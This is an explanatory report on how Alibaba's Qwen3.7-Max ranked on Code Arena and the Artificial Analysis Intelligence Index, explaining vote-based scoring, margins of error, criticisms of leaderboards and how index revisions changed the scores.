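Terminal-Bench 2.1 lasted a little longer. On 1 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 87.6% and GPT-6 Astra had 87.3%. Vals AI has since replaced the test with Terminal-Bench 4.0. The developers had already made a harder version 3.0, with 74 tasks, because many of the older tasks had become so easy that they no longer distinguished strong models. In the developers' runs, Claude Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on version 3.0, according to Terminal-Bench.

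Models that scored close together on SWE-bench Verified were also further apart on the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0. GLM-5.2, the successor to one of Qwen3.7-Max's rivals, scored 82.8% in Vals AI's SWE-bench run, within six points of Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, Opus 4.8 solved 21.1% of the tasks and GLM-5.2 solved 5.1%.

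## What did fourth place on Code Arena mean?

Unlike SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, which check a model's work with automatic tests, Code Arena has people try out web apps built by two models and vote for the one they prefer. Fourth place therefore shows how much voters liked Qwen3.7-Max's apps compared with other models'. They liked its apps about as much as Claude Opus 4.6's, and more than those of the OpenAI and Google models on the board at the time.

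### From a prompt to a vote

Arena was still called LMArena when it launched Code Arena in November 2025. One of the example prompts in LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* is "Build a markdown editor with dark mode." (Markdown is a way of formatting text with symbols, such as asterisks around a word to put it in italics.)

When a visitor enters this prompt, Code Arena sends it to two models and hides their names. Each model works as an agent in its own sealed-off environment. It plans the app, then creates, reads and edits files through tool calls while the visitor watches. Once both apps are running, the visitor can type text into each editor to check the formatting, then switch on dark mode. Both apps might format the text correctly, but one might show black letters on a black background in dark mode. The visitor can ask for further changes before voting.

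Arena wants voters to consider whether the app does what it should, is easy to use and matches the request. They also judge the design, including what Arena calls "taste". They can look at the code but don't have to.

Voters don't always pick a winner. *WebDev Arena*, by Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues, analyzed the votes on Code Arena's predecessor in early 2025. Visitors called 7.8% of the comparisons a tie and marked both apps as bad in another 18%, often because the code didn't run. Apps with errors stay in the comparison, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, so a model that often produces broken apps loses votes.

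### From votes to a score

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. Each AI model gets one number, and the difference between two numbers gives the chance that one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two scores. If they are equal, each model has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points gives the stronger model a 64% chance, and a lead of 400 points gives it 91%. The scale comes from Elo, the rating system for chess players, so many reports call Arena scores "Elo". An Elo rating changes after every game because players improve or decline. AI models stay the same, as Vichare and colleagues point out, so Arena can calculate all the scores together from the whole record of votes.

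Qwen3.7-Max had 1,541 points, and Claude Opus 4.7, with reasoning turned on, had 1,567 in a ranking from Arena (2026) dated 5 June. The 26-point gap gives Qwen3.7-Max a chance of 1/(1 + 10^(26/400)), or about 46%, of winning a decided vote. If the two models met 100 times and 26 of the votes had no winner, as on the older board, Opus 4.7 would win about 40 comparisons and Qwen3.7-Max about 34.

The method can compare two models even if voters never saw them side by side. If A beats B 60% of the time, A is about 70 points ahead. If B also beats C 60% of the time, A is about 141 points ahead of C and should beat it 69% of the time. Real votes don't always follow this pattern. For example, people might prefer A to C only 55% of the time because C's designs happen to look good next to A's. The method then chooses the scores that best fit all the votes.

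Arena publishes a margin of error with each score, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the rankings, calculates it at the 95% level. With 2,000 decided votes, chance alone makes a model's win rate uncertain by about 2.2 percentage points in either direction. Between evenly matched models, one percentage point of win rate equals about seven points of score, so the margin should be about ±15. That matches a February ranking from Arena (2026), in which a model with 2,113 votes had a margin of ±15.

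### Fourth, second or level with its neighbors

In an announcement reposted in traeai's *Qwen3.7 Max (20250517) debuts at #4 in Code Arena*, Arena called Qwen3.7-Max the top model from a Chinese lab and "on par with Claude Opus 4.6" for web development. *Alibaba’s Qwen Beats OpenAI, Google in AI Coding Rank* (Jungco, 2026) reported that it scored 1,541 and that Claude models held the other four places in the top five.

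The table shows that score alongside nearby ones. The Claude figures come from a copy of the board that AITNT News (2026) published on 27 April, a month before Qwen3.7-Max entered. The approximate scores, from late May, come from *Qwen3.7-Max vs Claude, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6* (2026), a blog post by the training company Build Fast with AI. The GPT-5.5 figure is estimated from the gap the post gives between first and eleventh place.

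| Model | Score | Margin | Votes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning on | 1,571 | ±15.8 | 1,800 | 27 April |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,565 | ±14.3 | 2,100 | 27 April |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 1,551 | ±9.7 | 5,200 | 27 April |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,548 | ±9.2 | 6,100 | 27 April |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1,541 | – | – | 26 May |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,525 | ±8.3 | 8,100 | 27 April |
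| GLM-5.1 | about 1,525 | – | – | Late May |
| Kimi K2.6 | about 1,510 | – | – | Late May |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | about 1,495 | – | – | Late May |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1,480 | – | – | Late May |

In April, four Opus entries had more than 1,541 points, but only three ranked above Qwen3.7-Max in late May, so at least one must have lost points. It was presumably Opus 4.6 without reasoning, which had to lose only seven.

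Qwen3.7-Max's margin was probably about ±16. That was the margin for Alibaba's later Qwen4-Max when it entered the board with about 1,800 votes, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly report on Arena's rankings. To compare two models, you have to combine their margins. For Qwen3.7-Max and Opus 4.6, that gives

√(16² + 9²) ≈ 18 points

The two were at most about ten points apart, so the votes could not show which was better. The gap of about 16 points to GLM-5.1 was also too small to be sure of. Opus 4.7 with reasoning was probably better, since it was 26 to 30 points ahead and the combined margin of error was about 23. Qwen3.7-Max's lead of about 60 points over GPT-5.5 was too large to be chance. Its true position was therefore between third and about sixth. This uncertainty is normal for a new entry. In February, the fourth-place model had a margin of ±16,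 and Arena listed its possible rank as fourth to seventh.

The ranking also depends on whether you count entries, models or developers. Arena lists a model with and without reasoning as two entries, so the three entries above Qwen3.7-Max came from two models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic made both, which put Alibaba second among developers. TMTPost's *Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max Rises to Global Second in AI Programming Benchmark* (2026) counted by developer, but readers could easily take its headline to mean that only one model had done better.

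Qwen3.7-Max ranked above the best models that OpenAI, Google and the other Chinese developers had on the board. Build Fast with AI listed GLM-5.1 sixth, Kimi K2.6 eighth, Gemini 3.5 Flash tenth and GPT-5.5 eleventh. DeepSeek V4 Pro, on the board since April, also ranked lower.

GPT-5.5's low place shows how narrow the ranking is. In Vals AI's runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, it scored more than 15 points higher than Qwen3.7-Max. Build Fast with AI attributed the low place to voters preferring Claude's leaner code. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since most people presumably vote on the app and not on its source code. They may have preferred the way the other models' apps looked and worked.

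### What the board covers

Arena called the board "Code Arena: Frontend" in its announcement. The front end of a website is the part people see and use, such as the product pages and shopping cart of an online shop. The back end runs on the company's servers, where it stores orders, checks passwords and charges credit cards. A model could do very well on Code Arena without being able to build a reliable back end.

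The board includes more than simple pages. Since February 2026, Arena has divided it into two categories, one for apps that fit into a single document and one for larger, multi-file apps written with React, a popular set of tools for building websites. Arena opened a separate ranking for complete apps, including the back end, on 28 July, two months after Qwen3.7-Max's result.

Most requests on the older board were very short, with half at 11 tokens or fewer and three quarters at 29 or fewer. Website design was the largest category at 15.3% of prompts, followed by games at 12.1% and copies of existing apps at 11.6%. A prompt like "Build a game of chess" specifies almost nothing, so a model that produces attractive layouts and colors has an advantage. Programmers at work more often have to follow detailed requirements and fit new code into programs other people wrote.

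A model's strengths can also vary between kinds of app. Vichare and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the weakest models at building games but did much better in other categories. Arena has since divided web development into seven categories and found that model rankings can differ considerably between them, so a games developer can't choose a model from an overall score of 1,541 alone.

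A model's score also depends on how Arena runs it. The older board normally required models to write their code in a fixed format. When the researchers removed that requirement, OpenAI's o1 gained 13 points, o3-mini gained 24 and a Gemini model gained 89, although the last figure came from only 405 votes. Code Arena replaced the fixed format with tool calls, but it still runs most models in a harness that Arena chose. GPT-5.5 appeared on the board twice, once in OpenAI's own Codex harness. Qwen3.7-Max was about 26 points behind the leader, and a different harness could plausibly change a score by that much.

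### Thirteenth on the text board

The Qwen3.7-Max preview ranked 13th in May on Arena's text board, where people ask for anything from a poem to an explanation of a tax rule and vote on the written answers. That looks much worse than the later version's fourth place on Code Arena, and it is a little surprising because Alibaba had tuned the preview for conversation.

The two ranks are hard to compare because scores on the text board are much closer together. According to IT之家, 26 points separated first from tenth place on the text board in the last week of November, compared with 77 on the front-end board. Kimi K3 was 22nd on the text board but only 39 points behind the leader, so it would lose about 56% of decided votes against that leader. Qwen4-Max was ninth on the front-end board but 70 points behind, so it would lose about 60%.

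Even questions about code can produce a different ranking from Code Arena's. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) includes a separate coding list from October, where the Qwen3.7-Max preview scored 1,524 (±18) and Qwen3.8-Max also scored 1,524. On the front-end board that week, Qwen3.8-Max scored 1,672, well over 100 points more than Qwen3.7-Max had ever scored there. People could see Alibaba's progress between the two models much more easily in finished web apps than in answers to coding questions.

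### Objections to Arena's rankings

The best-known criticism of Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers from Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions. It concerned Arena's text board, but part of it could apply to Code Arena. The researchers found that a few large developers could privately test many unreleased versions of their models and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4.

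Picking the highest-scoring version raises a model's score even if all the versions are equally good. If ten identical versions each received 2,000 votes, the highest score would be about 12 points above their true level on average, enough to move a model several places where scores are close.

Arena replied that any developer could test unreleased models, that this policy was public, and that new votes after a release correct a lucky score. In September 2025, it introduced a "preliminary" label for models that developers had tested anonymously. A model keeps the label after its release until it receives enough new votes.

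Alibaba put the preview on Arena's text board before the release. It isn't public whether Alibaba also tried several versions on Code Arena. Qwen3.7-Max's score later fell by 11 points, which is within the ordinary margin of error for a new entry. The fall is therefore not evidence that Alibaba selected its best-scoring version, although picking the best of ten equal versions would lead to a fall of about that size.

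The version on the board may also differ from the one on sale. In April 2025, Meta took second place on the text board with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation and did not release. Alibaba's case is much milder because the version on Code Arena was only three days older than the one on general sale, though no one has shown that the two would get the same score.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also objected that developers get very unequal amounts of data from Arena. It estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models had together received less than a third. Developers can use this data to train their models for the prompts and tastes of Arena's visitors. Arena disputed parts of the analysis.

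Access to private data may matter less for front-end work, because many prompts are easy to guess. On the older board, visitors often clicked on a sample prompt on the main page. They asked for a copy of the code editor VS Code 4,189 times and for a copy of WhatsApp 3,385 times. When Vichare and colleagues removed duplicates, the number of votes fell by 40%, from 103,096 to 61,473. The order of the models barely changed, which suggests the repeated prompts had not distorted the ranking much, but a developer could still practice on them. Alibaba was at least measuring a very similar skill with QwenWebDev, its internal web page test.

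Another weakness is that a few votes can change the ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first on Arena's text board. This is a worst case, because the researchers chose the votes that most affected the order. But near ties like the one between Qwen3.7-Max and Opus 4.6 are easy to reverse. If Qwen3.7-Max had 2,000 decided votes, reversing about 20 of them would have moved its score by seven points.

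Arena removes votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns and votes in which a model has revealed its identity. In May 2026, it reported two biases in votes it had begun collecting by turning some ordinary chats into comparisons. People favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena corrected for both biases on its text, image, search and document leaderboards. It did not mention Code Arena, so these biases may not have affected Qwen3.7-Max's score there.

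The hardest objection to answer is that people vote on what they can see. A login page can look excellent but store passwords unsafely, and an app can work well for five minutes even though no one could maintain its code. Better statistics can't correct this, because the voters never learn about the problem. It matters less for a quick prototype or a landing page, where appearance is a large part of the job. Alibaba named prototypes among the model's intended uses, and for those Code Arena is probably a better guide than SWE-bench.

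### How the ranking changed after May

Qwen3.7-Max had 1,537 points on 5 June and 1,530 on 19 June. The small decline mattered much less than the arrival of stronger models. Claude Fable 5 joined the board on 10 June and had 1,654 points by 19 June, according to Arena (2026). GLM-5.2 joined on 16 June and had 1,593, ending Qwen3.7-Max's run of about three weeks as the top Chinese model.

In July, a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, led the leaderboard. It had overtaken Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SMARTmania's *Nový fenomén Kimi K3*. Anthropic soon regained the lead with Claude Opus 5. Qwen3.8-Max entered in August with 1,668 points, in fourth place like Qwen3.7-Max before it, according to Daily News' *Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max Reaches #4 on Frontend Code Arena Leaderboard*. Kimi K3 was just ahead with 1,676.

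The next table compares Alibaba's models with the leader at each date. The last column is the share of decided votes that the leader would win against Alibaba's model.

| Date | Alibaba's model | Score | Leader | Score | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Qwen3.7-Max | 1,537 | Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning on | 1,567 | 54% |
| 19 June | Qwen3.7-Max | 1,530 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,654 | 67% |
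| August | Qwen3.8-Max | 1,668 | Claude Opus 5 (Max) | 1,705 | 55% |
| 23–29 November | Qwen4-Max | 1,752 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,822 | 60% |

Qwen3.7-Max went from winning nearly half the votes against the leader to losing two in three within two weeks, although the model had not changed. Each new Max model then closed much of the gap with the leader.

### Why a score moves when the model doesn't

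The most common reason is that early scores are rough estimates. Claude Fable 5.2 entered the board in November with 1,838 points from 1,215 votes and a margin of ±21, IT之家 reported. A week later it had 1,824 points from 2,042 votes, and after another week 1,822 from 2,159. The model could lose these 16 points without changing, because the later scores were within the first score's margin. Qwen3.7-Max lost 11 points, falling from 1,541 to 1,530.

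New opponents can also change a score. The Bradley–Terry method uses a single score to predict how a model will do against every opponent. If Qwen3.7-Max was level with Opus 4.6 but lost to Claude Fable 5 more often than its score predicted, the next calculation would lower its score a little. Between 5 and 19 June, the board gained more than 38,000 votes and five models.

Scores changed unevenly in June. Qwen3.7-Max lost seven points, MiniMax-M3 lost 23, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro gained five and IBM's small Granite 4.1 stayed at 1,201. Arena could add 50 points to every score without changing any prediction, since predictions depend only on the differences between scores. But the uneven changes fit a mixture of chance and new opponents better than a shift of the whole scale.

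Voters' expectations also change. An app that impressed people in May may look ordinary after they see what newer models build, and they may start asking for harder things. Arena sometimes changes which votes it counts, too. In July, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's Code Arena score using only votes from 1 July onwards.

Qwen3.7-Max scored 1,530 in June, and Qwen4-Max scored 1,752 in November. If the scores were directly comparable, the 222-point gap would mean that Qwen4-Max wins 78% of decided votes against Qwen3.7-Max. The gap is probably right in direction and rough size, but it isn't an exact measure of progress because the two scores come from different calculations, with different voters and opponents.

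### Who leads now

In the week of 23 to 29 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 1,822 points and Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 1,820. Their margins were ±15 and ±11, so they were effectively tied. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was third with 1,773, closely followed by models from Google and OpenAI. Qwen4-Max was the highest-ranked Chinese model, in ninth place with 1,752 points. Its margin was ±16, so its score was not clearly different from that of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which was fourth with 1,769. The model in 30th place had 1,637 points, over 100 more than Qwen3.7-Max had in June.

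Two more Chinese models, GLM-5.4 and MiniMax-M4, joined the board on 2 and 3 December, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026).

Arena now also ranks models by how they behave in longer coding sessions. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) uses signals such as whether the model finished the task, how reliably it used the command line, and whether the user praised it or complained. Claude Fable 5.2 led that list too on 22 November, by 107 points compared with two on the front-end board. Qwen4-Max was 21st of 69 models, twelve places lower than on the front-end board.

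## Where did it stand on the Artificial Analysis index?

Qwen3.7-Max scored 56.6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in May 2026. It had the highest score of any Chinese model and was 3.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which led the index when Alibaba announced Qwen3.7-Max. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many kinds of tests into this single score, whereas Code Arena compares models on one kind of work.

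### Ten tests in one score

Artificial Analysis changes the tests every few months, so scores are comparable only within one version of the index. Version 4.0 applied from January to June 2026. Vyas lists its ten tests in four categories:

| Category | Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA | Produce presentations, analyses and other documents that people make at work |
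| Agents | τ²-Bench Telecom | Help a simulated customer whose phone service has a fault |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | Carry out difficult tasks by typing commands into a computer |
| Coding | SciCode | Write Python code for scientific research problems |
| General | AA-LCR | Draw conclusions from very long texts |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions, or admit that it doesn't know |
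| General | IFBench | Follow precise instructions |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions from many fields |
| Scientific reasoning | GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions |
| Scientific reasoning | CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems |

Each category makes up a quarter of the index, so a model that improves by 8 points across one category and stays the same in the others gains 2 points overall.

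Artificial Analysis runs all the tests itself, giving every model the same instructions and no worked examples. It lets reasoning models write as much as their developers allow, and retries up to 30 times if a service fails to respond. Testing every model itself avoids a weakness of Alibaba's own tables, which sometimes compare models tested in harnesses chosen by different developers.

Identical conditions can still suit some models better than others. On Terminal-Bench Hard, a model had at most two hours, 100 turns and one million tokens of input per attempt. The harness resends the whole history at every turn, so a model that adds 5,000 tokens per turn reaches the input limit on its 20th turn. Artificial Analysis found that the limits mostly stopped models that were stuck in a loop, but they were much tighter than the five hours per task that Alibaba allowed in its own Terminal-Bench runs.

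Some of the tests also relied on other AI models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was also in the ranking, judged GDPval-AA by comparing two models' work on the same task. Artificial Analysis replaced this single judge with a panel of three in June. In τ²-Bench Telecom, an older Qwen model simulated the customer.

### Fourth, fifth or seventh?

The table shows scores on version 4.0 of the index. Scores with a decimal are from May. The whole numbers are from late April, when Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) compared the leading open models.

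| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 60.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 57.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 57.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 56.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 55.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 54 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 52 |
| Qwen3.6-Max preview | Alibaba | 51.8 |

Qwen3.7-Max is fourth in this table, but *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* ranked it "fifth or seventh", depending on whether a model's reasoning settings are counted separately. Six entries were ahead of it in a copy of the ranking from 31 May, in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026). The new Claude Opus 4.8 led with 61 points. GPT-5.5 appeared three times, with 60, 59 and 57 points at its highest, high and medium reasoning settings. The other two entries were Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro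 Preview. The six entries came from four models, so Qwen3.7-Max was seventh by entry and fifth by model. Those four models came from three companies, so Alibaba was fourth among developers.

Only 0.7 points separated Qwen3.7-Max from Opus 4.7, and 0.6 separated it from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The choice of tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard alone could account for those gaps. The test had 44 tasks, so a different set of similar tasks could easily have moved a model's score by seven points. If the test made up about a sixth of the index, that would move the total by more than a point. The three models were effectively level, and GPT-5.5 was probably somewhat better.

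Qwen3.7-Max led the other Chinese models by about 2.6 points. GLM-5.1 isn't in the table, but it can't have scored more than 52, because Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked DeepSeek V4 Pro second among open-weight reasoning models on 24 April, behind Kimi K2.6. Qwen3.7-Max didn't lead on GDPval-AA, the test closest to the office work Alibaba advertised. It was rated 1,546, while DeepSeek V4 Pro had 1,554 in April, GLM-5.1 had 1,535 and MiniMax-M2.7 had 1,514, so the four were about equally good on this test. These ratings use the same scale as Arena scores and shift as new comparisons come in. Kimi K2.6's rating fell from 1,520 to 1,484 in four days.

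The longer trend was more impressive, as Alibaba cut its gap to the top score from about ten points in January to between four and five in late May. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of the index in January, the best models scored 50 or less, according to VentureBeat. Alibaba's best model at the end of that month, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, scored 40. By late May, the top score had risen by about 11 points and Alibaba's by almost 17. Both measurements used the same tests, so the comparison is fair.

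### Where the 4.8 points came from

Qwen3.7-Max scored 4.8 points more than the preview of Qwen3.6-Max. Artificial Analysis reported these changes on four of the tests:

| Test | Qwen3.6-Max preview | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| CritPt | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.9% | 38.1% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 43.9% | 50.8% |
| GDPval-AA | 1,504 | 1,546 |

The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is the most certain. Artificial Analysis uses 2,158 questions from the exam, so a gain of 9.2 percentage points means about 200 more correct answers. Its result also supports Alibaba's own reported score of 41.4%, which was only 3.3 points higher. On SWE-bench Verified, by comparison, Alibaba's reported score was 11.6 points higher than Vals AI's.

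The share of correct answers on CritPt more than tripled, but the model still failed about six times in seven. The Terminal-Bench Hard result is less certain because the benchmark has only 44 tasks. With three attempts at each, successful attempts rose from 58 to 67 out of 132. On GDPval-AA, a 42-point lead means the judge should pick the newer model's work in about 56% of comparisons, excluding ties.

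The weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) published for the next version of the index give a rough idea of how much these gains added to the score. Humanity's Last Exam had a weight of 12%, so a gain of 9.2 points would add 1.1 to the index. The Terminal-Bench gain, weighted at 16%, would also add about 1.1, and the CritPt gain, weighted at 6%, would add 0.6.

Much of the improvement therefore came from better answers to hard questions in science and other fields. The gain on the office tasks was small, even though Alibaba had promoted the model mainly as an agent.

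### Fewer answers and fewer mistakes

AA-Omniscience is the one test on which Qwen3.7-Max got worse by one measure and much better by another. The original version had 6,000 factual questions, and a model could decline to answer. Two measures matter here:

score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (all questions − right)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model failed to get right. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining or answering only in part, not the share of all its answers that were wrong.

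Between the two models, accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) fell from 37.7% to 30.1%, while the hallucination rate fell from 44.2% to 22.9%. For the older model, 62.3% of questions did not get a correct answer, and 44.2% of those is 27.5% of all questions. Its score was thus 37.7 − 27.5, or about 10. For Qwen3.7-Max, the same calculation gives 30.1 − 16.0, or about 14. In numbers of questions:

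| Result | Qwen3.6-Max preview | Qwen3.7-Max | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2,262 | 1,806 | −456 |
| Wrong | 1,652 | 960 | −692 |
| Declined or partly answered | 2,086 | 3,234 | +1,148 |

Qwen3.7-Max gave 456 fewer right answers than the older model and 692 fewer wrong ones. It was somewhat selective in what it left unanswered, since withholding 1,148 of the older model's answers at random would have removed about 660 right answers and only about 490 wrong ones. When Qwen3.7-Max did answer, it was right 65% of the time, up from 58% for the older model.

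For an agent, this is an improvement. If a model preparing a budget admits that it doesn't know a tax rate, it can look the rate up with a search tool. If it makes up a number, every total that depends on it will be wrong, and the user may not notice. With these numbers, the newer model's trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least two-thirds as much harm as a right one does good (456/692 ≈ 0.66). In medicine or law, a wrong answer can easily do more harm than that.

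The objection is that the test doesn't penalize a model for declining to answer. Someone who gets no answer has still wasted time, and Qwen3.7-Max failed to give a full answer to more than half of the questions. A person who can easily check the answers, such as someone looking for leads on an obscure subject, would be better off with the older model, which gave 2,262 right answers.

The hallucination rate is also misleading because it falls when a model declines questions it could have answered correctly, and it is zero for a model that declines everything. A model that gets 3,000 questions right, gets 1,000 wrong and declines 2,000 has a rate of 33%, because it answered 1,000 of the 3,000 questions it didn't get right. If it then declines 1,000 questions that it used to get right, it still makes 1,000 mistakes, but its rate drops to 1,000/4,000, or 25%.

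The score of right minus wrong answers is harder to inflate, but a model that declined every question would still get 0, which is higher than the −34 that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported for Qwen3-Max-Thinking in January. Qwen3.7-Max scored 14 and placed sixth. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 33, even though Qwen3.7-Max had the lowest hallucination rate among the leading models, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*.

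On balance, the model got better at recognizing what it didn't know, but by less than the halved hallucination rate suggests. It may also have known less than its predecessor, since the two are separate models and some of the drop in correct answers could come from facts the newer one never learned. Requiring both to answer every question would show whether it did. Together, the changes in accuracy and hallucination rate add only about 0.2 points to the index under version 4.1's weights of 8% for accuracy and 4% for avoiding hallucinations.

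### Fourteen steps per task

The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reported that Qwen3.8-Max, the model's successor, took 64 steps per task on Artificial Analysis's agent benchmark, GDPval-AA, compared with 14 for Qwen3.7-Max. The new model's rating of 1,739 was 468 points higher, so judges should prefer its work about 94% of the time.

This version of the test allowed 250 turns, so Qwen3.7-Max usually stopped long before it had to. It made 1,158 tool calls in the 35-hour run, but there it always had a running time to improve. A presentation has no such measure, so the model has to assess the slides itself, and it apparently rated them good enough too early. It may also have lacked the skill to find and fix more problems with extra steps.

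Qwen3.8-Max's persistence meant that it read 15 times as much input, because the harness resent the whole conversation at each step. But the result suggests that Alibaba's 35-hour run was a poor guide to how long Qwen3.7-Max would keep working on ordinary office tasks.

### How 56.6 became 47

On 16 June, less than four weeks after Alibaba announced Qwen3.7-Max, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.0 of its index with version 4.1. The new version dropped IFBench because the best models' scores on it had become too similar. Terminal-Bench 2.1 replaced Terminal-Bench Hard, and a test with bank customers replaced one with phone-company customers. GDPval-AA allowed more turns and used new judges and a new scale. Agent tests, not counting Terminal-Bench, rose from 25% to 34% of the index.

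The models stayed the same, but their scores fell:

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 | −8 |

The models' scores fell by different amounts between the two versions of the index, so subtracting a fixed number doesn't convert one version's scores into the other's. DeepSeek V4 Pro even overtook Kimi K2.6. Qwen3.8-Max scored ten points higher than Qwen3.7-Max on the same version. Its 56 on version 4.1 doesn't show that Alibaba had made no progress, because Qwen3.7-Max's 56.6 came from the older version.

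A change of scale on GDPval-AA lowered the ratings of both Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max, although neither model had become worse at office work. The new scale sets the work of human experts at 1,000. Kimi K2.6 scored 1,520 at its release in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026), and 1,190 on the new scale in July, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The 468-point gap between Qwen3.7-Max and its successor implies a rating of 1,271 for Qwen3.7-Max, down from 1,546.

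The new version of the index gave more weight to harder agent tasks, and Qwen3.7-Max, though sold as an agent model, looked weaker against the best American models. Its gap to GPT-5.5 grew from 3.6 points to about nine, and its lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro shrank from almost five points to two.

The later figure of 47 for Qwen3.7-Max is from *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, which also listed Qwen3.8-Max at 58 and Kimi K3 at 60. The Decoder had given the three models 46, 56 and 57, respectively. The scores probably differ because of an update on 6 August, in which Artificial Analysis (2026) improved the grading and most scores rose slightly.

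Scores dropped again in September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, which had become too easy, and added two harder tests. One of them, AA-Briefcase, simulates weeks-long business projects involving thousands of files. Removing an easy test can lower a score a lot. GPQA Diamond had a weight of 6%, and Alibaba had reported 92.4% on it for Qwen3.7-Max, so the test would have contributed about 5.5 of the model's 46 points.

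| Date | Index version | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 4.0 | 56.6 | Not yet released |
| Early August | 4.1 | 46 | 56 |
| After the August update | 4.1.1 | 47 | 58 |
| 27 October | Probably 4.3.2 | 29 | – |
| Late November and 1 December | 5.0.1 and 5.0.2 | No score | 34 |

Artificial Analysis calculated that the October score of 29 was one point above the median for similarly priced models. On 25 November, it listed the model's score on version 5.0.1 of the index as not available and recommended the model's successor. The last figure for Qwen3.8-Max is for a version that Alibaba released in September.

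A score for Qwen3.7-Max on version 5 would also be hard to interpret, because the index now includes questions with images. In HLE-Diamond, a revised form of Humanity's Last Exam, 272 of the 1,000 questions include an image. A model that can't process images gets only the text, but Artificial Analysis still grades it on all 1,000. The May version, which Alibaba designed only for text, would therefore lose points on the image questions.

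### Chinese and American models since then

Models from other Chinese developers soon passed Qwen3.7-Max. On version 4.1 of the index, GLM-5.2 scored 51, and Kimi K3 entered in third place in July with 57, three points behind Claude Fable 5 and two behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six developers with a model above 50, up from two in early June. Moonshot AI was one of them, and GLM-5.2's score puts Z.ai among them too.

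By mid-August, Qwen 3.8 27B, a small Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters, had a higher score than Qwen3.7-Max. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, pointed out that the 27B model was only a point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion.

The index's scale keeps changing, so the time between the releases of comparable models is a better guide to the gap than the difference in points. Kimi K3 passed Claude Opus 4.8 by a point seven weeks after Opus 4.8 came out. Qwen3.8-Max matched Opus 4.8 in August, more than two months after its release. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, which led the index with 63 points after the August update. Kimi K3 was again three points behind the leader.

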